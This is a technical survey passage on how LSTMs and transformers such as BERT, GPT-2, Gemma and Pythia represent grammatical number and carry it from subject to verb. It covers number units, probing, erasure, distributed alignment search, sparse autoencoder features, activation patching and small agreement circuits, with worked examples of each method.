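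The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for the number units. Removing this unit alone had no comparable effect on accuracy. Removing all the structure-tracking units together lowered accuracy on sentences with attractors, though in one condition the result was only marginally significant. Other units probably also help control the gates.

The circuit bears on whether networks learn a rule or a set of shortcuts. The same two units carry number across adverbs and prepositional phrases, and a unit that follows clause structure controls their gates. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that superficial heuristics cannot entirely explain the network's agreement. But the network still relies on one such heuristic, the short-range units, for most easy sentences.

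### Singular as the default

The English network predicts a singular verb by default and needs information from the subject to predict a plural. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, split its verb scores into a part that comes from the subject and a part that comes from the learned constants in the gates. Using the constants alone, the network picked the singular verb almost every time, so it was right on 98.8% of sentences with a singular subject and a plural attractor, and on none with a plural subject and a singular attractor. Researchers later found this kind of coding in transformers too.

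The plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common in the training text, so word frequency doesn't explain the default. Unit 988 is still necessary despite the default, because without it the network can't reliably produce a singular verb after a plural attractor.

### A prediction about nested clauses

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* tested whether this mechanism was specific to one English network by studying 20 Italian LSTMs, 19 of them newly trained from different random starting points. With a plural subject and a singular attractor, removing two units lowered average accuracy to chance, and removing more lowered it to about 10%, which again suggests that the networks default to the singular. In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit had the same gate pattern as units 776 and 988. In seven networks, one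 unit encoded both numbers, with positive values for one and negative values for the other. A similarly small set of units carried grammatical gender from nouns to adjectives.

A mechanism this small should have trouble with two long dependencies at once. In "the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", the number units have to store the number of "son" until "avoids", so they can't also store the number of "girl". The short-range units switch to the number of "fathers" before the network reaches "loves". The network should therefore get the outer verb right and the inner one wrong. If "girl" is right next to its verb, as in "the son that the girl loves avoids", the short-range units may be enough to get the inner verb right.

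The Italian network behaved as predicted. It did well on the outer verb and made more errors on the inner verb, even when the inner verb was next to its subject. When a phrase separated the inner verb from its subject and the two subjects differed in number, the network's accuracy on that verb fell below chance. In most of those cases it gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject, which the number units were storing.

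To compare the network with people, the researchers showed 61 Italian students sentences one word at a time and asked them to press a key when they noticed an error. Like the network, the students missed more agreement errors on inner verbs than on outer ones, even though the outer subject is always farther from its verb. But they stayed above chance on the long inner dependency, though only narrowly (p = 0.028). Contrary to a second prediction, lengthening the inner clause did not significantly increase the effect of a mismatch between the two subjects. The students also had 40 practice sentences in each session and feedback after every answer, so Lampinen's objection about unequal test conditions applies here too.

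A correct prediction is good evidence for the mechanism in this network, but the same failure can have other causes. The GPT-2 transformers that Lakretz and Desbordes tested have no memory cells to fill up, yet they also fell below chance on the inner verb when a singular inner subject stood between two plural nouns ("the keys that the man near the cabinets holds"). They fell below chance only in this case, so the nearest noun may have contributed to their errors.

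LSTMs are also not inherently limited to storing one number. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, trained six kinds of recurrent network on an artificial language full of nested dependencies. In one LSTM, a single unit carried the numbers of several nouns at once. All six kinds handled longer distances than those in their training data, but none reliably handled deeper nesting, not even those with an added memory designed for nested structures. The networks had learned to track only as many subjects as their training text required.

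### What later researchers took from this work

Yao and colleagues count these LSTM studies among the earliest attempts to identify the mechanism behind agreement. Their procedure became a model for later studies. The researchers found components by removing them, tracked their values word by word, used the weights to work out what controls them, and derived a prediction about untested sentences. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) still uses the template with a prepositional phrase, and finds neurons for the noun's number at the start of the sentence and for the verb's number just before the verb.

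Removing one unit at a time misses information that several units share, so the researchers found the short-range units only by using another method. In the Italian networks, no single unit's removal reduced accuracy to chance. The experiments also used artificial sentences, built from 20 nouns and 15 verbs in English, and the role of unit 988 was visible only in those artificial sentences.

The result may depend on the architecture, since transformers lack the gates that LSTMs have. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies* suggests that LSTMs store number in single units because each gate acts directly on one cell, which makes a single cell the easiest place to protect a simple feature.

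## How transformers represent grammatical number

Most researchers studying transformers have looked for number along a direction in the space of a model's internal vectors, rather than in single units. A direction b is a vector with one weight for each unit, and the position of a vector h along it is the weighted sum h · b. If number has a direction, the vectors for singular nouns lie towards one end and those for plural nouns towards the other, even if no single unit differs much between them. Several directions together span a subspace.

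Every linear probe classifies vectors by a weighted sum of their components and so defines a direction, but the model does not necessarily use that direction to choose a verb.

### Reading number and using it

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, call an encoding functional if the model uses it to make predictions, and spurious if a probe can detect it but the model does not use it. They tested which kind BERT has by erasing number from its vectors and checking whether agreement got worse. To erase number, they trained a linear probe, removed its direction from the vectors, and repeated this with new probes until none could recover number. For nouns, they had to remove between 17 and 70 directions, depending on the layer. They then ran BERT with the altered vectors on the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues, with the verb hidden.

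Probes could read a noun's number at its own position in all 12 layers, but BERT relied on it there only in the earlier ones. Erasing number at the subject lowered accuracy by 22 to 32 percentage points in the first six layers, by 9 in layer 7 and by 4 in layer 8, and made no difference from layer 9 on. At the position of the hidden verb, probes could read nearly all the number information by the middle layers, but erasing it had almost no effect until layer 9 and lowered accuracy by 23 to 33 points in the last three layers. When number is erased there before layer 9, BERT can presumably retrieve it again from other positions. Removing as many random directions lowered accuracy by at most one point in any layer after the word embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each word before its first layer.

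BERT also encodes number separately for nouns and verbs. Erasing the verb directions from the subject did not hurt its performance, and neither did erasing the noun directions at the hidden verb. A single probe trained on both kinds of word could still read the number of either one perfectly, because one boundary happens to separate singular from plural in both encodings.

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, had earlier changed information in BERT instead of erasing it. They changed information about which clause a word belongs to, rather than about number, because a model needs it to pick the right noun. In "the skater the officers love is happy", "is" lies outside the relative clause "the officers love" and so agrees with "skater". They found eight directions that separate words inside a relative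 clause from words outside it, using only past-tense sentences so that the verbs would not reveal number. Then they moved the hidden verb's vector towards the "inside" end. If BERT uses this information as English grammar requires, it should now make the verb agree with "officers".

The probability of the wrong verb form was initially 8%, and the largest increase was 14 percentage points, in layer 7. Moving the vector towards "outside" lowered the probability by at most 2 points overall, but by up to 16 in sentences that BERT had originally got wrong. As predicted, the probability changed little when the two nouns had the same number or when there was no relative clause. Here too, probes could detect the information in every layer, but only changes in layers 5 to 8 had the predicted effect.

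Directions found on one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly. This is some evidence that BERT uses a general mechanism rather than a collection of separate shortcuts. But even with an increase of 14 points, BERT still chose the right verb most of the time. Either the eight directions missed much of the clause information, or BERT also relies on something else.

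### Erasing and reversing number

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, applied the same kind of change to number itself and got a much larger effect. A vector in BERT has 768 entries, and one can rewrite it as a sum of 768 directions of length 1, all at right angles to one another:

h = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ₇₆₈b₇₆₈, where λⱼ = h · bⱼ.

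Each λⱼ is the vector's position along direction bⱼ. Suppose that the first k directions hold the subject's number and the rest hold everything else, and that flipping the signs of λ₁ to λₖ turns singular into plural. The intervention is then

h′ = h − α Σ λⱼbⱼ,

where the sum covers only the k number directions. Each λⱼ in the sum becomes (1 − α)λⱼ, and all the other positions stay the same. With α = 1 the number positions become zero, which erases number. With α = 2 they become −λⱼ, so the new vector is the mirror image of the old one. A larger α pushes the vector further onto the opposite side.

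In a two-dimensional example, number lies along b = (0.6, 0.8), with positive values for singular. The vector h = (2, 1) has a component along b of λ = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so h represents singular. The direction at right angles to b, (0.8, −0.6), represents everything other than number.

| α | New vector | Position along b (number) | Position along (0.8, −0.6) (everything else) |
|---|---|---|---|
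| 0 (no change) | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 | 1 |
| 5 | (−4, −7) | −8 | 1 |

Reversal is a stricter test than erasure, because damage alone could lower accuracy to 50% but not to nearly zero. The method assumes that singular and plural lie on opposite sides of zero. If singular nouns had the value 2 and plural nouns 6, flipping the signs would give −2 and −6, and neither would resemble the value for the opposite grammatical number.

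To find the directions, Hao and Linzen used the same repeated probing as Lasri and colleagues. They trained a probe on 4,000 vectors from the positions of singular and plural subjects and scaled its weights to length 1 to get b₁. They then erased b₁ from all the vectors by applying the formula with α = 1, and trained a second probe on the result. Because the vectors no longer vary along b₁, the second probe's direction, b₂, is at right angles to it. They repeated this up to eight times. One probe is not enough because the model may encode number along several directions, and a probe needs only one of them to separate singular from plural. Too many rounds would also be a problem, because 768 directions would cover the whole space and the intervention would flip everything the vector contains.

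Hao and Linzen tested BERT on sentences with a relative clause between the subject and a hidden "is" or "are". Without intervention, BERT chose the right form 91.7% of the time. When they flipped the number directions at every word position in layer 8, it chose the wrong form 84.6% of the time. The result was similar in 25 other versions of BERT trained from different random starting points.

These figures come from the strongest setting tested, with eight directions and α = 5. It pushes a vector four times as far onto the opposite side as a mirror image would, perhaps further than any real sentence does. Weaker settings gave the same pattern with smaller effects. The experiment shows that BERT's choice of verb depends on these directions, but not that they contain all of BERT's information about number. Ravfogel and colleagues also used eight directions and an equivalent strength, so strength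 does not explain their smaller effect. They altered a different kind of information, and only at the hidden verb.

A strong intervention might also change much besides grammatical number. To check this, Hao and Linzen applied theirs to words other than nouns and verbs and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text's words less well. Perplexity did not rise, whereas flipping eight random directions instead raised it by a factor of about 53. The number directions therefore contain little information that BERT needs to predict unrelated words.

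### When the sentence gives number twice

Flipping number at the subject alone had much less effect in layer 8, where BERT still chose the right verb 57.5% of the time. This is partly because some of the sentences mark the subject's number on more than one word. In "the author that admires the teachers is happy", both "author" and "admires" show that the subject is singular, while in "the author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" does.

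When the subject was the only cue, flipping its vector in any layer up to layer 6 brought accuracy close to zero. When there was a second cue, flipping the subject's vector had no effect, and neither did flipping the vectors of the subject and the embedded verb together. Hao and Linzen conclude that a second cue leads BERT to spread the number over several positions. The separate encodings for nouns and verbs suggest another explanation for part of this result. Hao and Linzen found their directions on subject nouns, so flipping them at "admires" may have left the verb's own encoding of number intact.

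Lasri and colleagues found independent evidence that other positions carry the subject's number. Accuracy fell by only about 10 points when they prevented the hidden verb from attending to the subject across a range of layers, but by up to 40 when they prevented every position from attending to it. Most of the information about the subject's number therefore reaches the verb through other words.

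In layers 10 to 12, flipping the noun directions had no effect at any position. Hao and Linzen then trained new probes at the position of the hidden verb, and flipping the directions found there lowered accuracy to 7.6% in layer 12. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that a layer does not encode number linearly, because the researcher may have used the wrong directions.

### Finding a direction by its effect

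A probe learns to classify vectors, and only afterwards does the researcher check whether its direction affects the output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead trains a direction for its effect on the output. It works on minimal pairs such as "the author near the senators" and "the authors near the senators". Given a direction a of length 1, DAS takes the vector from the first sentence and replaces only its position along a with that of the second:

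h′ = h₁ + (h₂ · a − h₁ · a) a.

In the two-entry example, if the plural sentence had the position −1.5 along b, the singular vector (2, 1) would become (2, 1) − 3.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.1, −1.8). The new position comes from a real sentence, so the swap cannot overshoot along that direction as a reflection with α = 5 can. DAS starts with a random direction a and adjusts it, without changing the model's weights, until the swap maximizes the probability of "are" after "the author near the senators" and of "is" after the plural version.

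Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared DAS with six other ways of choosing a direction. They used nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 29 linguistic tasks, three of them on subject-verb agreement. For each task they trained on 400 examples and tested on 100 others. Their score for a swap is the logit difference before the swap minus the difference after it. If a swap changed the original verb's probability from 0.20 to 0.05 and the other verb's from 0.05 to 0.20, the score would be 1.39 − (−1.39) ≈ 2.77. They took the score at the highest-scoring word position in each layer and averaged these scores over the layers.

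A method trained on the model's output might learn to produce the right answer even if the model has no mechanism for it. Arora and colleagues tested for this by replacing the two correct answers with arbitrary words, so that the "right" next word was "dog" after a singular subject and "give" after a plural one. A language model would not normally connect number with these words, so a method that succeeds on this task has created the connection itself. Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on this control task. It can exceed the real score because a swap sometimes moves the control words the wrong way, which makes the control score negative.

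The table gives results for Pythia-1b. "Difference in means" is the average vector for one class minus the average for the other. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, without using labels.

| Method | Agreement across a prepositional phrase: score | Agreement: selectivity | All 29 tasks: score | All 29 tasks: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
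| DAS | 5.81 | 4.74 | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 4.78 | 6.26 | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference in means | 3.86 | 5.00 | 3.17 | 3.09 |
| PCA | 0.36 | 0.47 | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Whole vector replaced | 4.91 | 6.27 | 4.23 | 4.29 |

DAS had the largest effect by far, but subtracting the control removed about two-thirds of that effect over all tasks. The ordinary probe was more selective than DAS in every model with at least 160 million parameters. DAS also had a larger effect than replacing the whole vector with the one from the other sentence. This would not be expected if DAS only transferred the model's own information, so it must partly be changing the output by other means.

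The methods differ much less on agreement. Swapping a vector's position along the one direction found by a linear probe changed the verb almost as much as replacing the entire vector, with scores of 4.78 and 4.91. So at the best position in each layer, nearly all the number information that affects the verb lies along one direction that a linear probe can find. PCA failed, presumably because the sentences differ in so many other ways that number accounts for little of the variation.

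Arora and colleagues trained a separate direction for every task, layer and word position. Their results therefore do not show whether a model uses the same direction across constructions, as we would expect if it had learned a general rule for agreement.

### Plural as the marked form

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) compared grammatical constructions using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's vectors as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction that is usually either absent from a given vector or present with some positive strength. They studied Pythia-70m in detail, then looked for number features in the word embeddings of two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

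Their sentence pairs differed only in the number of one noun, as in "the man in the park" and "the men in the park". For each feature, they took its value on the noun in one sentence and inserted it into the other. They measured the model's preference for singular over plural forms across 367 verbs, because features that affect only "is" and "are" may relate to tense instead of number. A feature's strength is the share of the gap in preference between the two sentences that the swap closes. For example, if the preference was 2 after "man" and −2 after "men", and inserting the value from "man" raised the second figure to 0.5, the strength would be 2.5/4, or about 0.63.

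Nearly all the number features found in the embeddings were high for plural nouns and low for singular ones. Giving a plural noun the singular noun's value therefore amounts to removing a plural feature, and the opposite swap adds one. In each model, the same plural feature led in all three constructions, and the table shows its strength.

| Model | Construction | Plural feature removed | Plural feature added |
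|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | across a prepositional phrase | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| | across a relative clause | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| | inside a relative clause | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2b | across a prepositional phrase | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| | across a relative clause | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| | inside a relative clause | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | across a prepositional phrase | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| | across a relative clause | 0.46 | 0.69 |
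| | inside a relative clause | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Only one singular feature in the three models' embeddings passed the threshold of 0.2. This feature, found in Llama, mattered only inside relative clauses and had a strength of 0.32 in both directions. In Pythia, some singular features also appeared in a separate set of longer sentences.

Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark plural and treat singular as the default, much as English spelling adds an "s" to "key" for the plural and nothing for the singular. This account fits Pythia's output stage, where one feature favours singular verbs by default and plural nouns affect the verb mainly by suppressing that feature. It also fits the earlier LSTM, which defaulted to singular, and Bock and Miller's speakers, who were influenced more by plural nouns than by singular ones.

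The evidence for a singular default varies across models. Removing a plural feature worked better than adding one in Pythia and Gemma, but adding worked better in Llama, so the case for a singular default in Llama rests on the near absence of singular features. The method may partly explain that absence. A sparse autoencoder has to describe each vector with few features, and it can use one fewer by leaving the more common value unmarked. A probe could then identify a scale from singular to plural along the same line that a sparse autoencoder represents as a plural feature.

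The number of features is also uncertain. Pythia had eight plural features in sentences with a relative clause before the verb. Their removal strengths add up to 3.6, whereas those of independent features would add up to about 1, so the eight must overlap, and removing one probably removes part of the others. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders split some features that belong together. Still, the split follows a pattern. One feature was strongest on words for people, such as "women" and "farmers", another on words for objects, such as "lamps" and "wires", and a third on words to do with art, religion and learning. The larger models had fewer features for number, and one was clearly dominant in each model.

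A single dominant feature for all three constructions looks like the shared representation that a general rule would need, but it does not identify the subject. Word embeddings do not depend on the sentence, so "keys" has the same plural feature whether it is the subject or an attractor. The embedding of "deer" cannot specify its number, because the singular and plural have the same form. In "one deer", the model has to get the number from "one".

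## How number travels from the subject to the verb in a transformer

In "the keys to the cabinet", attention heads have to carry the grammatical number of "keys" to "cabinet", where the model predicts the verb. Probing activations and erasing directions in them show where a model holds the number at each layer. Researchers mostly use activation patching to find the components that move it.

### Patching one minimal pair

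To find the heads that carry number, a researcher can take each head's output at "cabinet" from the run on "the keys to the cabinet" and insert it, one head at a time, into the run on "the key to the cabinet". With invented logits, the results might look like this:

| Run | Logit of "are" | Logit of "is" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural sentence | 9.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Singular sentence | 6.0 | 9.0 | −3.0 |
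| Singular sentence, head A from the plural run | 7.5 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| Singular sentence, head B from the plural run | 6.1 | 9.0 | −2.9 |

The two sentences are 6 points apart. Head A closes 4 of those points (67%), and head B closes 0.1 (about 2%). At least for this pair, then, head A is on the route from the subject to the verb and head B is not.

Both *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommend the logit difference for measuring a patch's effect. Probabilities are less suitable because the same change in a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, the logit difference can improve because a patch damages the model and lowers the wrong answer's logit, so it helps to check the two logits separately.

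The direction of patching also matters. Inserting values from an intact input into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while inserting corrupted values into an intact input tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. If two heads carry the same information and either is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but disrupting one changes nothing because the other still works. If the model needs both heads, restoring one does nothing, while disrupting either breaks the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda add that some backup heads contribute only when the main head fails. In one study, backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so disrupting a head that normally adds 1.0 to the logit difference would reduce the difference by only 0.3.

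Patching measures a component's whole effect, including what passes through later components. Direct logit attribution measures only what the component adds to the final scores itself:

direct contribution = f · (u(are) − u(is)),

where f is the vector that the component adds to the residual stream, and u(are) and u(is) are the columns of the output matrix for the two verbs. Suppose u(are) − u(is) is (0.2, 0), and head A adds (2, 1) in the plural sentence and (−2, 1) in the singular one. Its direct contributions are 0.4 and −0.4, so swapping its output changes the logit difference directly by 0.8. Patching changed it by 4.0. The other 3.2 points must come from later components that respond to the head's output.

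### Two patterns in GPT-2's neurons

Patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied it to gender bias in language models, with a change to the prompt as the treatment and single neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues then used it in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), the first large causal study of agreement in transformers.

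Their starting point is the ratio y = p(wrong form) / p(right form), where "right" always refers to the original sentence. They define two effects:

total effect = y(subject's number swapped) / y(original) − 1

indirect effect = y(original sentence, one neuron swapped) / y(original) − 1

Suppose that after "the key to the cabinet" a model gives "is" a probability of 0.20 and "are" 0.01, so y is 0.05. After "the keys to the cabinet" the probabilities are reversed and y is 20. The total effect is 20/0.05 − 1 = 399, or a change of about 6 in the logit difference, as in the table above. If setting one neuron to its value from the plural sentence raises y from 0.05 to 0.06, that neuron's indirect effect is 0.06/0.05 − 1 = 0.2.

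Finlayson and colleagues measured these effects in five sizes of GPT-2, with 300 prompts for each of six structures.

| Structure | Example | Subject next to verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | the athlete *confuses* | yes |
| Inside an object relative clause | the friend that the lawyers *like* | yes |
| One adverb | the kids gently *admire* | no |
| Two adverbs | the father openly and deliberately *avoids* | no |
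| Prepositional phrase | the mother behind the cars *approves* | no |
| Across an object relative clause | the farmer that the parents love *confuses* | no |

When the subject stood next to the verb, average total effects ranged from about 1,000 to 5,000, depending on the model. Adverbs increased the effects, perhaps because an adverb signals that a verb is coming. Phrases and clauses containing another noun reduced them. Larger models did not have consistently larger effects. These averages are means of ratios, so a few sentences with extreme values can dominate them.

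GPT-2 also preferred the correct verb more strongly after plural subjects than after singular ones, in every structure. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may default to plural verbs, which would be the opposite of the LSTM's singular default. But a singular default combined with a strong plural signal could also produce a larger margin for plurals.

When subject and verb were adjacent, the indirect effects of the top 5% of neurons in each layer kept rising towards the last layers. When anything came between them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the end. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has two mechanisms, one of which works only when subject and verb are adjacent.

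The architecture probably explains part of this contrast. After "the athlete", the model predicts the verb from the subject's position, so the number doesn't have to move. If another word follows the subject, a neuron at the subject can affect the verb prediction only through a later attention layer, so neurons in the last layer can't affect it. But *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) found the same two patterns across languages and architectures, including masked models like BERT, which predict a hidden verb at the verb's position. The need to move the number therefore probably isn't the whole explanation.

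Of the two other models that Finlayson and colleagues tested, Transformer-XL had both patterns, while XLNet had a single pattern for all six structures. They suspect that XLNet's training on many word orders keeps it from developing a separate mechanism for adjacent words. In GPT-2, structures that linguists would consider similar also shared more of their most important neurons. This suggests that GPT-2 uses partly overlapping sets of neurons for different constructions.

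### Why looking at the subject is not enough

Finlayson and colleagues found no clear result for attention heads, although attention must be involved whenever the subject and verb are apart. Swapping single heads in the small GPT-2 had positive and negative effects that roughly cancelled out and may have been noise. Setting heads to zero gave more consistent results, but the most important head was in the first layer and always attended to the second word, regardless of sentence structure. If several heads carry the number in parallel, swapping them one at a time would miss most of their joint effect.

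A more obvious way to find the right heads is to look for those that attend from the verb to its subject. Earlier work had identified four such heads in the small GPT-2. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) tested whether they affect the model's predictions. The test used 48 sentence openings such as "The woman by the window is" and compared the probabilities of continuations such as "amused", which fits the woman, and "dusty", which fits the window. On the paper's scale, 1 means the model responds as if the woman were the only noun, and 0 means it responds as if the window were.

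GPT-2 scored 0.94. When Timkey and Linzen forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun, the score fell to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the woman as the subject. They also compared these heads with random sets of four others. The subject-attending heads did not have a significantly larger influence on the measure based on pairs of continuations, but they narrowly did on a second measure based on all possible next words. The experiment bears on agreement only indirectly, because it tests which noun the model treats as the subject after reading the verb, rather than which verb form it chooses. It shows that an attention pattern is weak evidence that a head controls a prediction.

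Redundancy is one likely reason for this, and a much smaller model has less of it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained a transformer with two layers and one head per layer on template sentences that mark number only on the subject. In three of four training runs, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb position to the subject lowered accuracy to about 50%. In the fourth, part of the information took a second route through the first layer.

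### The number signal in Gemma 2B

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found a single attention head with a large effect. They studied Gemma 2B, a Google model whose 18 layers are numbered from 0, as in the other circuits below. They used pairs such as "The executive that embarrassed the manager has" and "The executives that embarrassed the manager have". "Embarrassed" has the same form with singular and plural subjects, so only the subject shows which verb is right.

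They first patched the whole residual stream at each position and layer. In the early layers, replacing the stream at the subject was enough to change the verb. The number reached the last word mainly through the attention block at layer 13. By then, "that" and "embarrassed" had also received information from the subject. They then patched individual heads at the last word and singled out head 7 of layer 13. Head 4 of layer 17 also helped, while head 7 of layer 17 worked against the right verb.

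Most of the direct contribution to the logit difference came from the feed-forward parts of layers 13 to 16, especially from neuron 2069 in layer 13. Gemma's feed-forward neurons multiply two values, so their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Positive activations of neuron 2069 raise the scores of "are" and "were", and negative ones raise the scores of "is", "was" and "has".

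To see whether the head drives this neuron, Ferrando and Costa-jussà multiplied the head's output by one set of the neuron's input weights. The result was positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. Several neurons in later layers responded similarly to the head. The head's outputs also separated into singular and plural groups along their first principal component. PCA had failed in Arora and colleagues' comparison, which applied it to whole vectors. It works here, presumably because this head's output varies mainly with number.

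The head spreads its attention broadly over the sentence, so its attention pattern would not have revealed its role. Head 4 of layer 17 attends mostly to the subject noun but has a smaller effect. By layer 13, words after the subject already carry information about it, so a head can pick up the subject's number without attending to the subject itself.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà then repeated the analysis with Spanish pairs such as "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante era" and "Los ingenieros que ayudaron al cantante eran" ("the engineer/engineers who helped the singer was/were"). The same three heads stood out, with the same positive and negative effects. The last feed-forward layer contributed more this time. One of its neurons is active only after plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English.

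The strongest evidence for a common signal comes from an intervention. They took the principal component from 50 English examples and added it to the head's output at the last word of Spanish sentences:

new output = old output ± α × (English number direction).

Adding the direction after singular subjects made the model prefer plural Spanish verbs, and subtracting it after plural subjects made the model prefer singular ones. The other likely next words stayed mostly the same. In one example, the singular forms of "to be" ("era", "es" and "fue") dropped out of the ten most likely words, and the plural forms "son" and "eran" entered.

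They chose α so that the added vector was as long as the head's entire output. The result therefore shows that the direction controls the verb in both languages, but not that a normal-sized signal has the same effect. They also studied only one model and two related languages. But *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) has since found overlapping heads across many languages with verb agreement.

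### Eighteen neurons and one head in Pythia-1b

Yao and colleagues traced a fuller path from the subject to the verb in Pythia-1b. They found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, which they describe as a sparse picture of the model's main route for number rather than the complete mechanism. They found this circuit in the fully trained model, which used a different route earlier in training.

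| Part | Position and layers | Size | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifier neurons | subject, layers 1–12 | 10 neurons | respond to plural nouns |
| Transport head | last word, layer 13 | head 7 | brings number to the last word |
| Pro-agreement neurons | last word, layer 14 | 3 neurons | favour the right verb form, one after plural subjects and two after singular |
| Anti-agreement neurons | last word, layers 14–15 | 5 neurons | oppose the right verb form, four after plural subjects and one after singular |

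The amplifier neurons are plural detectors. One of them, in layer 5, averages an activation of 3.3 on plural nouns and −0.1 on both singular nouns and non-nouns. So at this stage the model marks only plurals, which fits the plural features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found. But at the last word, singular and plural each have their own neurons. One neuron in layer 14 is active after plural subjects and promotes "are", "were" and "have", while another is active after singular subjects and promotes "is", "was" and "has".

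The five anti-agreement neurons resemble the head in Gemma that reduces the preference for the right verb. When Yao and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with their average values, the preference for the right verb grew by about 25%. They kept the neurons in the circuit because leaving them out would make it look more effective than the model's own mechanism.

They built the circuit partly by hand. They ranked neurons by multiplying each one's activation by an estimate of how strongly a small change in it would affect the verb, and added a few that other methods had picked out. They then removed three of these 21 candidates because they made little difference. They acknowledge that this involved judgment calls and that a smaller or more effective circuit may exist.

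### Necessity and sufficiency

To evaluate the circuit, Yao and colleagues measure the agreement gap G, the average logit difference between the verb that is right for the original sentence and the one that is right for its partner. On 192 test pairs with a prepositional phrase, G was +3.48 for the original sentences and −3.48 for their partners. From it they define two scores:

necessity = (G(original) − G(circuit averaged)) / G(original)

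sufficiency = (G(original) − G(circuit swapped)) / (G(original) − G(partner))

To measure necessity, they replaced every component in the circuit with its average over many sentences, which removed the information about number without supplying the opposite number. The gap fell from 3.48 to 0.76, so necessity is 2.72/3.48, or 78%. To measure sufficiency, they gave the components their values from the partner sentence. The gap moved from +3.48 to −2.29, so on average the model now preferred the wrong verb for the original sentence. Sufficiency is this shift of 5.77 divided by the 6.96 points between the two sentences, or 83%.

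For comparison, they did the same with the head and all the neurons in the layers and positions that the circuit covers, about 6,000 times as many neurons as the circuit contains. Necessity was 83% and sufficiency 88%, so the small circuit captures nearly all of the effect found in those layers and positions. The head alone scored 67% and 68%, but the amplifier neurons still matter because their effect on the verb passes largely through the head.

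Yao and colleagues also used DAS to find a single direction that carries number in the head's 256-dimensional output. That direction alone had a necessity of 71% and a sufficiency of 71%, slightly more than the whole head. The other 255 dimensions scored −5% and −3%, so they weakly opposed the correct verb. The head's contribution to agreement is thus one-dimensional, much like the number signal in Gemma.

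They had found the circuit using only sentences with a prepositional phrase, so other constructions are a more demanding test.

| Test sentences | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | the guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | the guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | the guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
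| Nothing in between | the guard | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | the origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

Yao and colleagues took 80 sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Half had singular subjects and half had plural ones, and the researchers wrote a partner for each sentence by changing the subject's number. These sentences have a far more varied vocabulary than the templates, but the circuit works almost as well on them. However, nearly all of them have a prepositional phrase after the subject, as in "the walls of the nave", so they test the circuit on new words more than on new structures.

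Yao and colleagues tested more directly whether models use one record of number for many constructions. They took the circuit's values from sentences with a relative clause and inserted them into sentences with a prepositional phrase and a subject of the opposite number. Sufficiency was 95 to 97%, even higher than when both sentences had a prepositional phrase. The signal from one construction can therefore control the verb in another, as we would expect of a general mechanism. However, the circuit fails on some altered sentences, such as those with an adverb just before the verb.

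### The routes that the circuit leaves out

Yao and colleagues left out some components that carry number. The largest is head 2 of layer 15, a second transport head whose own necessity and sufficiency are both at least 14%. They also left out neurons at the preposition. The main head takes number from both the subject and the preposition, and swapping only the subject's contribution had about twice the effect of swapping only the preposition's. So some of the information about the subject's number moves to a nearby word before it reaches the last word, as in Gemma and in Lasri and colleagues' experiments on BERT.

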